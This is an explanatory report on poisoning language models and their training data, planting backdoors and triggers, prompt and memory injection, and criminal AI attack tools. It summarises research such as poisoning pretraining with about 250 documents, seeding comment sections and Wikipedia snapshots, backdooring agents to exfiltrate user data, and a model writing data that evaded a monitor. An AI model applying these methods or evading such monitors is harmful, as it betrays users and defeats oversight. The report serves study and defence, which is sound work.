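# Data and model poisoning, and the criminal trade in AI attack tools

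## What poisoning, model tampering and AI attack tools are

Data poisoning means deliberately placing examples in an AI model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. In model tampering, an attacker directly alters a finished model, or the files that come with it, so that it harms the people who install it. Both compromise an AI system before anyone uses it. AI attack tools are AI models and software that criminals sell, share or misuse to attack other people's computers. The trade in these tools would exist even without model poisoning.

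Most of the concern today is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A model's behavior depends on its weights, billions of numbers set automatically during training. Nobody can reliably tell how a model will behave by inspecting its weights, so a hidden change can be hard to find.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attackers partly by what they control. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model's weights, or outside material, such as web pages, that the model reads while someone is using it. Anyone with an account can send the model inputs, which is called query access.

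### From web text to product

A company that trains a language model needs an enormous amount of text. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) may need 11 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, to make the best use of its computing power. Developers can't commission that much writing, so they scrape it from the public web. Anyone who can publish or edit a page that a crawler visits therefore has some chance of getting text into the training data. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can also buy one of the listed domains and put new content at the old address before the next developer downloads it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) consider such interference with the public web practically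 feasible, based on earlier work by Nicholas Carlini and others.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, turns the collected text into a model that can continue almost any passage. Only an employee of the developer or an intruder in its systems could interfere with the training run itself or with the weights as they come out of it.

The later stages, called post-training, turn the pretrained model into an assistant or agent. They use far less data, but of higher quality, including example answers written by people and human judgements about which of several answers is better. Developers often get this data from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could infiltrate those contractors, but add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less well.

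The developer then decides how to release the model. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through an API, which lets other programs send requests to the model. Outsiders can then query the model and sometimes train it further through a limited service. Or the developer can publish the weights. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. The original stays unchanged, but an attacker can alter a copy and upload it for others to find. The small firm, looking for a model on a public repository such as Hugging Face, may pick the altered copy. At this step the attacker needs permission to upload files and some way of making them look trustworthy.

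After downloading a model, the firm may fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Whoever supplies those examples can poison them. The firm may also load an add-on, a small file of extra weights that somebody else trained. LoRA is a popular method for making such add-ons, and *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* (2025), from the software security nonprofit OWASP, names it as a source of new risks.

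Last, the firm builds the model into its product, where it may connect the model to a search engine, company documents or a record of past conversations. If the firm also connects the model to tools, so that software carries out the model's outputs as actions, the result is an agent. The weights normally stay fixed from this point on, and an outside attacker works through what the model reads. Controlling a single web page may be enough. Different organisations often carry out these steps, so the firm at the end has seen very little of the earlier ones, and a flaw in one widely used model can turn up in many products.

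### Backdoors, triggers and payloads

Poisoning can make a model worse in general, or wrong about one chosen subject. It can also create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a trigger, which may be a particular word, string or situation. The payload is what the attacker wants the trigger to cause. In one experiment by Souly and colleagues, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, a model that refused harmful requests complied when the trigger followed them. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also lists visual patterns that people cannot perceive and styles of writing as triggers.

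Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered tests in which the model shows the attacker's behaviour. This rate means little alone, because a model that always answered in German would score 100 percent on a backdoor meant to switch it from English to German. Souly and colleagues therefore also recorded how often their model stayed in English without the trigger, and how often it did so when the input contained a string resembling the trigger. An attacker who wants to stay hidden needs high scores on all three measures, so that ordinary evaluations, which don't contain the trigger, show nothing wrong. Another common measure is the poison rate, the share of all training text that is poisoned. Earlier work on pretraining assumed rates such as 0.1 percent, which is a great deal of text for a large model.

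A tampered model has weights or accompanying files that someone has altered so that it harms its users. Like a model trained on poisoned data, it may contain a backdoor, and a user may be unable to tell which attack put it there. The two attacks require different access. A data poisoner supplies text that the victim trains on, whereas a tamperer edits or retrains the weights and passes on the result. Vassilev and colleagues call changes to the weights "model poisoning", as does much of the technical literature.

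### Did the weights change, and did someone intend it?

People also use "poisoning" for many other things. You can usually tell whether something is poisoning if you know whether the model's weights changed and whether somebody meant to change the system's behaviour.

| | What the attacker alters | Do the weights change? | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training examples | Yes, once a developer trains on them | Yes |
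| Tampered weights | The finished model | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt injection | Text that the model reads during use | No | Yes |
| Search or knowledge-base poisoning | Documents that the system looks up | No | Yes |
| Memory poisoning | Notes that an assistant keeps between conversations | No | Yes |
| Accidental bad data | Nothing | Yes, if a developer trains on it | No |

The weights matter mostly because damage to them is harder to repair. If a chatbot looks up a false page, deleting the page fixes the problem as soon as the search index updates. But a model that has already trained on the page keeps whatever it learned until someone retrains or replaces it.

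Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives instructions and data in one stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare it with SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs commands that an attacker has hidden in ordinary data. A user can inject instructions directly, or a third party can hide them in a web page, email or document. The victim of this second, indirect form is often the user who asked the model to read the material.

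A closely related attack uses planted documents. Many products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the relevant ones to the model along with the user's question. Researchers have shown that a single well-made document in the collection can steer the answers. The NIST taxonomy classifies this as indirect prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* (2025), however, counts manipulation of embedding data, the numerical form of text that such systems commonly search, as data poisoning. That is defensible if the concern is untrustworthy data of every sort, but it uses the same name for a problem that requires retraining a model and one that can be fixed by deleting a database entry.

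Memory poisoning is harder to classify by its effects, because they last. Some assistants save facts and preferences from one conversation to the next, and an outsider who gets an entry into that store can influence later answers. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 distinct attempts to do this from 31 companies, mostly through "Summarize with AI" buttons that carried an extra instruction to remember the company favourably. These were real businesses looking for recommendations, and the count covers attempts, whose effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. David Kasabji of the security company Conscia, interviewed in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), said that the effect of a prompt injection typically ends with the conversation, while an assistant may act on a planted memory weeks later. To the user this can look much like a poisoned model,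 but the model's weights are unchanged, other people's assistants are unaffected, and users can delete the entry if the assistant lets them see its memories.

Training data also contain many accidental errors. Li and colleagues name noisy and biased data among the causes of hallucination, in which a model confidently states falsehoods. They treat hallucination as mainly a reliability problem, with no active attacker. Intent can be very hard to prove, because a liar and a careless writer may produce the same false sentence, and a model trained on it learns the same thing in either case.

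### Four hard cases

Suppose an artist slightly alters images before posting them, so that any model trained on them will learn something wrong. This is data poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues define it by an adversary's control over part of the training data, so the act counts as poisoning regardless of who owns the images or whether the developer had any right to take them. Li and colleagues describe a laboratory attack that uses the same mechanism, in which poisoning made a model write about one concept when shown a picture of another. The artist may have much the better moral case, and many people would call the act self-defence. It need not involve a backdoor, because an artist who wants the model to fail on ordinary requests does not need a secret trigger. If no developer trains on the images, the artist has only attempted poisoning.

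It is less clear whether a propaganda site written for crawlers counts as data poisoning. The usual example is the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites. Observers mostly agree on its intent. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) calls the network "almost certainly intended" to shape the responses of certain language models, and the American Sunlight Project, cited in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), also thought it was aimed more at chatbots than at human readers. Its effect on model weights is less certain. DFRLab found the network's content in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training, along with other signs that models had ingested it, but this doesn't show how much any model's answers changed. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a small audit in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*,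 offers another explanation for why chatbots cite these sites. The citations came almost entirely in reply to narrow questions on which reputable sources had published little, which suggests that the chatbots' search engines had found nothing better. It seems fair to describe the network as attempted data poisoning, though its success is unproven.

The third case is a model file with sound weights and malicious code. Some file formats can run a program when someone loads the model, and OWASP treats this kind of malware as a risk beyond data poisoning. That distinction is right if poisoning is judged by the weights, because the model would still answer exactly as its developer intended while the attacker's program ran on the user's computer. The model has still been tampered with, since someone altered the accompanying files to harm whoever opened them.

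A false web page can also mislead a chatbot that finds it through a web search, even if the chatbot was never trained on it. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published an article on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the claim, he recounted in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. This was very likely search poisoning, because a web search takes seconds, while collecting text, training a model on it and releasing the result takes far longer than a day. Schneier (2026), in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, nevertheless introduced the story with the words "All it takes to poison AI training data is to create a website". Another journalist tried to take first place with a rival article and failed. Germain guessed that several other pages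 had by then repeated his claim and given it more weight in search. If a developer later trains a model on his article, it could also become poisoned training data, though one page may have no detectable effect.

### Attacks on AI and attacks made with AI

In all of these cases, the target is an AI system or the people who rely on it. Criminals also use AI against other targets. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* mentions, citing reports by Google and OpenAI, that they routinely use it to repurpose malware, identify vulnerabilities, translate text and write phishing messages, which trick people into handing over passwords or money. "AI attack tools" are mainly products for this kind of work. A criminal AI service sells access to a model or AI tool for use in crime. An attack framework is software that directs AI agents through the steps of breaking into a network.

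The two subjects overlap in places. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. A criminal who jailbreaks a commercial chatbot to get help with malware is attacking one system in order to attack another. With an open-weight model, the criminal can instead retrain the weights until the model stops refusing. Although this deliberately changes the weights, the result is not a tampered model in the sense above, because its users get what they wanted and the harm falls on other people.

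Stolen API keys also link attacks on AI systems to attacks that use them. An API key is a secret code that a provider uses to identify a customer and bill them for using a model. A thief who has one can run a criminal service at the customer's expense. Malware disguised as AI software exploits the demand for AI but may involve no model. The victim installs what looks like a chatbot and gets a program that steals passwords. An attacker who hijacks an AI agent through prompt injection may be able to turn it into an attack tool by making it run code or send out private data.

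## How poisoned examples change what a model learns

Training processes a poisoned example the same way as any other, regardless of who wrote it or why. The developer's software gives the model an input, compares the model's answer with the one in the data, and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the two closer.

The loss is a number that measures the gap between the two answers. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, an early paper on backdoors, describe training as a search for the weights that make the sum of the losses over all training examples as small as possible. If an attacker supplied some of the examples, that sum has two parts:

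$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n_c} \ell\big(F_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big) + \sum_{j=1}^{n_p} \ell\big(F_\theta(\tilde{x}_j),\,\tilde{y}_j\big)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $F_\theta$ is the model with those weights, and $\ell$ is the loss. Each $x$ is an input, and each $y$ is its answer in the data. In a language model, $x$ is a stretch of text and $y$ is the next token. There are $n_c$ clean examples and $n_p$ poisoned ones, which are marked with a tilde. "Arg min" means the weights that make the sum smallest, written $\theta^*$. Real training only approximates this minimum.

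The attacker controls only the second sum. To plant a backdoor, the attacker needs examples whose loss the model can reduce without increasing the first sum much.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a company trains a spam filter on 10,000 correctly labeled emails, half of them spam. The filter gives every word some points, adds up the points in an email to get a score $s$, and computes the probability of spam as $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The loss on an email is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the filter gives to the email's label in the data. After training, a typical spam email scores +3.9 and a typical legitimate one −3.9. In both cases the filter gives the correct label a probability of 98 percent, so the loss is about 0.02 per email, or about 200 in total.

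Now an attacker adds 50 ordinary spam emails that contain the nonsense word "quarnip" and are labeled "legitimate". The filter has no points for "quarnip" yet, so it scores these emails at +3.9 and gives "legitimate" a probability of 2 percent. Each email adds a loss of 3.9, for a total of about 196. Half a percent of the emails now cause almost half of the total loss, and training can remove nearly all of it by giving "quarnip" −7.8 points. The poisoned emails then score −3.9, like legitimate mail.

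This change doesn't affect the loss on the other 10,000 emails. None of them contains "quarnip", so its points never enter their scores, and training on them doesn't change its points. If the attacker had chosen the word "invoice", and 1,000 of the clean spam emails had contained it, the same change would have misclassified those 1,000 and added about 3,900 to the loss while removing 195. Training would have produced a far smaller change, and the attack would mostly have failed.

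Neural networks don't keep a separate weight for each word, so a planted rule can slightly disturb other behaviour. Training often also penalises large weights or large changes, which works weakly against every new rule. The disturbance can be very small. Gu and colleagues built a classifier of US street signs that read a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit sign, and its accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 1 percent.

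### Three aims and two measures

The "quarnip" attack is a backdoor, which relies on a trigger. Without a trigger, the same attacker could have caused general damage by mislabelling emails at random until the filter became useless, or caused errors on chosen inputs by labelling every email from one rival firm as spam. Spam filters were among the first systems for which researchers considered such attacks, including corrupting the training data to make a filter block legitimate mail.

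Attacks without a trigger are often easier to notice. Gu and colleagues describe an experiment in which an attacker poisoned 10 percent of the training data for a jointly trained model and made it misclassify one category 99 percent of the time. They expect routine testing to reveal such an attack because the model would do badly on the test set. An error on one particular email could escape that test, but it would be less useful to the attacker than a trigger that works on any email.

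A backdoor therefore needs high accuracy on clean inputs as well as a high attack success rate. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives 90 percent as an example of a high attack success rate. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) reports an average attack success rate of 99.19 percent and a clean accuracy of 98.34 percent, using 500 poisoned images. Another of its backdoors needed two triggers together. It worked on 99.95 percent of images with both triggers and 1.2 percent of images with only one, so someone who found just one trigger would rarely see the backdoor work.

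Backdoors in neural networks became a research subject in 2017. Gu and colleagues assumed that the victim had handed the whole job of training to the attacker. A few months later, Chen and colleagues assumed a much weaker attacker, who knew nothing about the model, had no access to the rest of the training data, and could interfere only by adding a few examples. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker could poison a large share of the data, such as 20 percent. Chen and colleagues added about 50 poisoned images to roughly 600,000, or less than 0.01 percent, and their attack on face recognition succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. They also showed that the trigger could be a physical object, by having different people put on a certain pair of reading glasses that let them all pass for the same target person.

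### Poisoning the later stages

Attackers can poison a language model at more points, with at least one in each stage of training. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor during pretraining. In post-training, a single supplier can provide a larger share of the training data.

Instruction data are sample requests with good answers. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) found that an attacker can poison them without adding harmful answers, which anyone reading the data might notice. The poisoned examples paired a trigger word with a short reply of agreement, and no answer in the training data contained anything harmful. With about 50 such examples, Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters agreed almost every time the trigger appeared, and often went on to fulfil dangerous requests that they would otherwise have refused. Attack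 success reached about 80 percent. The size of the full dataset, 1,000 or 10,000 examples, made little difference. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 also learned to agree but tended to stop there, so its own safety training seems to have limited the damage.

Preference data record which of two answers a person liked better. Developers commonly use them to train a reward model, which predicts such judgements, and then train the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A dishonest rater could favour harmful answers whenever a trigger is present. Planting a backdoor this way appears to take a lot of poisoned data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr in which a backdoor that worked on any request required poisoning at least about 5 percent of the preference data. In a set of 100,000 comparisons, that is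 5,000, which is probably more than one dishonest rater could supply. Part of the reason may be that the reward model has to learn the rule before the assistant can.

### Recordings of agents at work

Developers also train agents on recordings of other agents. A recording lists what an agent saw at each step, such as a web page or the output of a tool, and what it did next. Paying people to make thousands of recordings is expensive, so developers have a strong "teacher" model carry out tasks and train a cheaper "student" model on the recordings. The teacher may browse sites that strangers control, so the student's training data may include content those strangers wrote.

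Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested three ways to attack this process. An attacker could supply poisoned recordings, publish a base model that already contains a backdoor, or plant instructions in a web page or tool so that the teacher misbehaves while the developer is recording it. Each attack aimed to make the agent send a user's private information to the attacker's server. They used two standard tests for agents: τ-Bench, which simulates customer service with tools, and WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on websites. The students were Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

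In the customer service test, the researchers started with 4,000 clean samples. Adding 40 poisoned samples had no effect, and adding 80 gave an attack success rate of only 1 percent, but adding 100 gave a rate of 97 percent. Each experiment had three trials, so the exact point at which the rate jumps is uncertain. In the web test, 454 poisoned samples, about 1 percent of the data, gave a rate of 99 percent. The poisoned agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as cleanly trained ones, so a developer who only watched performance would have had no warning. At a poison rate of 5 percent, the attack worked 47 percent of the time on the 3-billion-parameter model and more than 99 percent on the larger models, which had 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

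The choice of trigger made a large difference. At the same poison rate, a trigger in ordinary language worked in 98.2 percent of web tests, while one made of random characters worked in 8.4 percent. Any rare word would work as a trigger for the spam filter above, but a language model apparently needs many more examples to learn a string unlike the text it has already learned from.

An attacker can plant instructions in a web page or tool without access to the dataset. The teacher follows the planted text, the developer saves the recording, and the student learns to do the same. Because the planted text also served as the trigger, Boisvert and colleagues tried it on the students before training to see whether prompt injection alone could explain the results. Its success rate rose from 17 percent before training to 100 percent afterwards in customer service, and from 41 to 92 percent on the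 web. Students trained on clean recordings would make a better comparison, because training on any recordings might change how readily a model follows text on a page, but the increase is large. Boisvert and colleagues estimate that even the strictest of four automated filters would have left enough poisoned recordings for the attack to work.

To test a backdoored base model, the researchers started with agents whose training data was 50 percent poisoned for customer service and 25 percent poisoned for the web. The attack still worked more than 90 percent of the time in customer service and every time on the web after further training on thousands of clean samples. Those proportions of poisoned data are very high, and a lightly poisoned model might recover more easily.

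### Narrow bad data, broad bad behaviour

In the attacks described so far, the model learned roughly what the attacker wanted, but models can also learn things that no training example shows. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) notes in its summary of this work that matched control datasets did not cause the effect.

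Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, again with 6,000 examples each. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Good advice on the same subjects had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice, which makes the problem harder to catch by skimming the data.

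The training objective may explain why this happens. A model can reduce its loss on thousands of bad answers by learning a narrow rule about code or by adopting a persona that gives bad answers in general. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) compared the two solutions and found that the general one reaches a lower loss and better withstands small disturbances. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they labelled a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in retrained versions.

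This has drawbacks as a method of attack. Wang and colleagues saw misalignment only when about 25 percent of the health data or 75 percent of the code was bad, although they warn that other kinds of poison work in much smaller proportions. Training the misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code almost completely reversed the effect. There is also some doubt about what the published misalignment rates mean. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues that researchers must distinguish real misalignment from a general loss of ability and from a narrow habit that spills over into other tasks, and shows that two models with the same overall rate can misbehave in different ways.

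*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Anthropic in which a Claude model, given enough attempts, could write training data that passed an automated monitor and still made a small research model misaligned. The researchers designed the test to favour the attacker, and the monitor resembled only one of several defences that Anthropic uses.

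### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Insecure code is visibly flawed, but in subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, the training data have no visible connection with what the model learns. The researchers told a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only the numbers from its output and trained a student model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the same one. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-class models and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. It generally required the teacher and student to start from the same base model, which would limit its usefulness to an attacker.

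The effect may also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on the size of the LoRA add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. In one case, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers with the system prompt from its training, but in 13 percent without it, not far above the original 9 percent. Clarke and colleagues later got a related effect while training all the weights of a small Gemma model, but in most runs it vanished as training went on. "Artifact" may therefore be too strong a word, though the effect can't be relied on to last.

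*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for a shared base model. It used ordinary-looking instruction data to pass a hidden fondness for targets such as Ronald Reagan or Catholicism from one model family to another, and none of the data filters tested reliably stopped it. The strength of the effect varied widely. One dataset made Qwen3-14B name Reagan as a favourite in 96 percent of tests, but Gemma-4-12B in only 6 percent. Success depended on the poisoned share of the dataset, not the number of poisoned examples, so 2,000 in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. Most of the experiments used entirely poisoned data, which makes the method more suitable for someone who supplies a whole dataset than for someone who slips in a few lines.

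### When clean data make the poison stronger

Clarke and colleagues found cases where adding clean data strengthened a poisoning attack, even though it lowered the poisoned share of the data. They told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model, Qwen3-8B, trained on these lists alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the same teacher had written for other users without the German instruction. A new student trained on both sets answered in German to 72 percent of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. The researchers call this homeopathic learning, after the pseudoscientific belief that dilution makes a remedy stronger.

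The extra training time didn't explain it, since training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German. Nor did a shortage of poison, since twenty times as many poisoned lists gave at most 4 percent. The same pattern appeared in other experiments, including some that had nothing to do with subliminal learning:

| Poisoned examples | Behaviour with the trigger | Model | Poison alone | Mixed with clean data |
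|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a German-speaking teacher | Answers in German | Qwen3-8B | 0% | 72.0% |
| Obsolete names for birds | Writes as if in the 19th century | Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Cheating on graded tasks | Gives misaligned answers | Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Mislabelled digits with a white patch | Reads other digits as 7 | Small image classifier | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The spam filter shows how this can happen. If the company had trained it on the 50 poisoned emails alone, nothing in the data would have indicated whether the ordinary spam words or "quarnip" made an email "legitimate", because every email would have contained both. But the 5,000 clean spam emails contained the same ordinary words and were labelled "spam", which left "quarnip" as the only explanation for the "legitimate" label.

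Clarke and colleagues express this idea in a simple statistical model. It estimates $T$, the fraction of the teacher's trait that the student shows when the trigger is present:

$$T = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

As before, $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. $q$ measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent the penalty that keeps the student close to its original state. A small $a$ makes it easy for the student to tie the trait to the task, and a large $c$ makes it hard to tie the trait to the trigger. With $a$ = 50 and $c$ = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a $T$ of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. The measured rate was 72 percent, but the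 researchers chose the constants for illustration, so its closeness to 0.76 is not evidence for the model.

The experiments agree with the formula in several respects. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instruction data, the German answers disappeared. In the cheating experiment, however, one common instruction dataset still raised the misalignment rate from 6.7 to 9.7 percent. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the backdoor. The formula cannot explain why a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b, learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

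Clarke and colleagues mostly tested small language models trained with LoRA, and did not test pretraining or full retraining of larger models. If the effect holds in those cases too, a developer could train a test model on a suspicious batch, find nothing wrong, and then create a backdoor by mixing the batch with good data.

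## How much poison is enough, and whether it survives later training

Most of the experiments described so far used small models, because training a large one from scratch costs too much to repeat for a study. The claim that attackers could poison the largest commercial models therefore rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Outsiders can get text into the data used for pretraining.
2. A backdoor takes a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents, however much clean text surrounds them.
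3. The planted behaviour survives clean post-training.
4. Larger models are no harder to poison than smaller ones.

If all four are true, a larger training set offers no protection against poisoning. Doubling the data gives attackers more places to plant text, and they need no more documents than before.

### Getting text into the training data

For years, researchers studied what poisoned data would do but mostly ignored how it would get into a dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to insert it.

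One way to poison a dataset is to buy lapsed domains that it still lists. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01 percent of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular datasets. Researchers bought some lapsed domains, served no images from them, and logged more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent of the dataset, got a chosen image misclassified 60 percent of the time. This method matters less for text, because collections such as Common Crawl store the pages themselves.

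Attackers could also poison training data through Wikipedia. Its editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, and a snapshot keeps any bad edit that was live when the software copied the page. Carlini and colleagues found the timing of this copying predictable enough that they estimated an attacker could get edits to 6.5 percent of English articles into a snapshot. The median for other languages was 8.2 percent. These estimates ignore bans and limits on editing speed, so the researchers don't expect anyone to reach such rates.

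The researchers edited no articles and poisoned no public dataset. They searched two image datasets and found no sign that anyone else had bought domains for this purpose. Six datasets now come with digital fingerprints that let a downloader reject any image that has changed, but this also rejects images that websites have resized or re-encoded for harmless reasons. Of the 2.9 million images still online from a 2018 dataset, only 1.1 million matched their originals.

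How much of a training dataset an attacker could poison by editing Wikipedia depends on Wikipedia's share of that dataset. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) puts that share at 4.3 percent for one open dataset, which would let an attacker poison up to 0.27 percent of the dataset. In Dolma 3, a newer dataset, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 percent of the documents, so the same edits would reach about 0.004 percent of them.

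Comment sections are a more general route. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely a planted comment is to end up in training data. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4 percent. In saved copies of such pages, they replaced real comments with their own text and ran the copies through the software used to prepare Dolma 3. The text extractor kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments, and 5.5 percent of those passed the filters for format, language and quality. For a page picked at random, the chance of success is therefore

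$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or 0.13 percent. To get 250 poisoned documents into the data, the number that was enough for Souly and colleagues, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and think automated commenting could manage it.

This estimate could be too high or too low. Most of those 190,000 pages have no comments, and an attacker who skipped them would need only about 6,300 comments to remain online. But the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, while the poisoned documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. If the amount of poisoned text matters more than the number of documents, the attacker would need over 200,000 comments. Neither study tested which matters more. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, where spam filters and moderators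 would remove some of the comments.

The content of the comments also matters. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini, gibberish survived in 1.2 percent of poisoned documents and a rare trigger string in 6.7 percent, but claims that one company's products were better than another's survived in 65.3 percent. Rewriting would stop most of the gibberish poison that the 250-document figure is based on, but would be much less effective against lies in ordinary English.

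Advertisers can also place text on other people's pages, but this does not get poisoned text into Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues examined over a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements, because the advertisements load only after the crawler has saved the page.

### A fixed number or a fixed share

Earlier researchers assumed poisoning rates that make large models look safe. If 0.1 percent of the training data had to be poisoned, an attacker would need 11 billion poisoned tokens for a model trained on 11 trillion.

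Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 0.6, 2, 7 or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

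The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The attack was about as strong on the largest model as on the smallest despite this roughly twentyfold difference, which suggests that the share of poisoned documents was not what mattered.

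As with "quarnip" in the spam filter, the reason may be that clean text without the trigger does little to contradict the planted rule. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which may offset any remaining dilution.

The same pattern appeared in the two experiments mentioned earlier. The researchers taught the switch from English to German to a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, at poison rates from 0.1 to 5 percent, and success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. For the backdoor that unlocks harmful requests, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and fitted a curve to the attack success rate (ASR):

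$$\text{ASR} \approx 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\,n_p}}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of training examples and $n_p$ the number of poisoned ones. On this curve, an 80 percent success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so the exact one means little, but the weak dependence on $n$ is clear in the data.

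The payload in the main experiment was mild, since a chatbot that produces gibberish after a strange string fails at that one request and harms nobody else. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model had learned to answer questions. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the natural objection that the experiment doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a much larger model to steal data.

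The number of poisoned examples an attack needs isn't always fixed either. In *Phantom Transfer*, the hidden fondness depended on the share of examples that were poisoned rather than their number. That attack had no trigger, so clean examples could directly counteract the poisoned ones.

Poisoned documents can teach a behaviour they don't contain. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models a secret answer to a secret prompt by poisoning less than 0.005 percent of the tokens, although neither appeared in the training data. They meant the method to let dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data.

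### What post-training removes

A backdoor planted in pretraining is of little use to an attacker if later training removes it. Souly and colleagues did not test realistic post-training, but their smaller experiments suggest that post-training could be a serious obstacle. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and fine-tuning on 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English almost eliminated it. But the fine-tuning was a harsh test, because it targeted the exact behaviour the attacker wanted, which a real developer wouldn't know.

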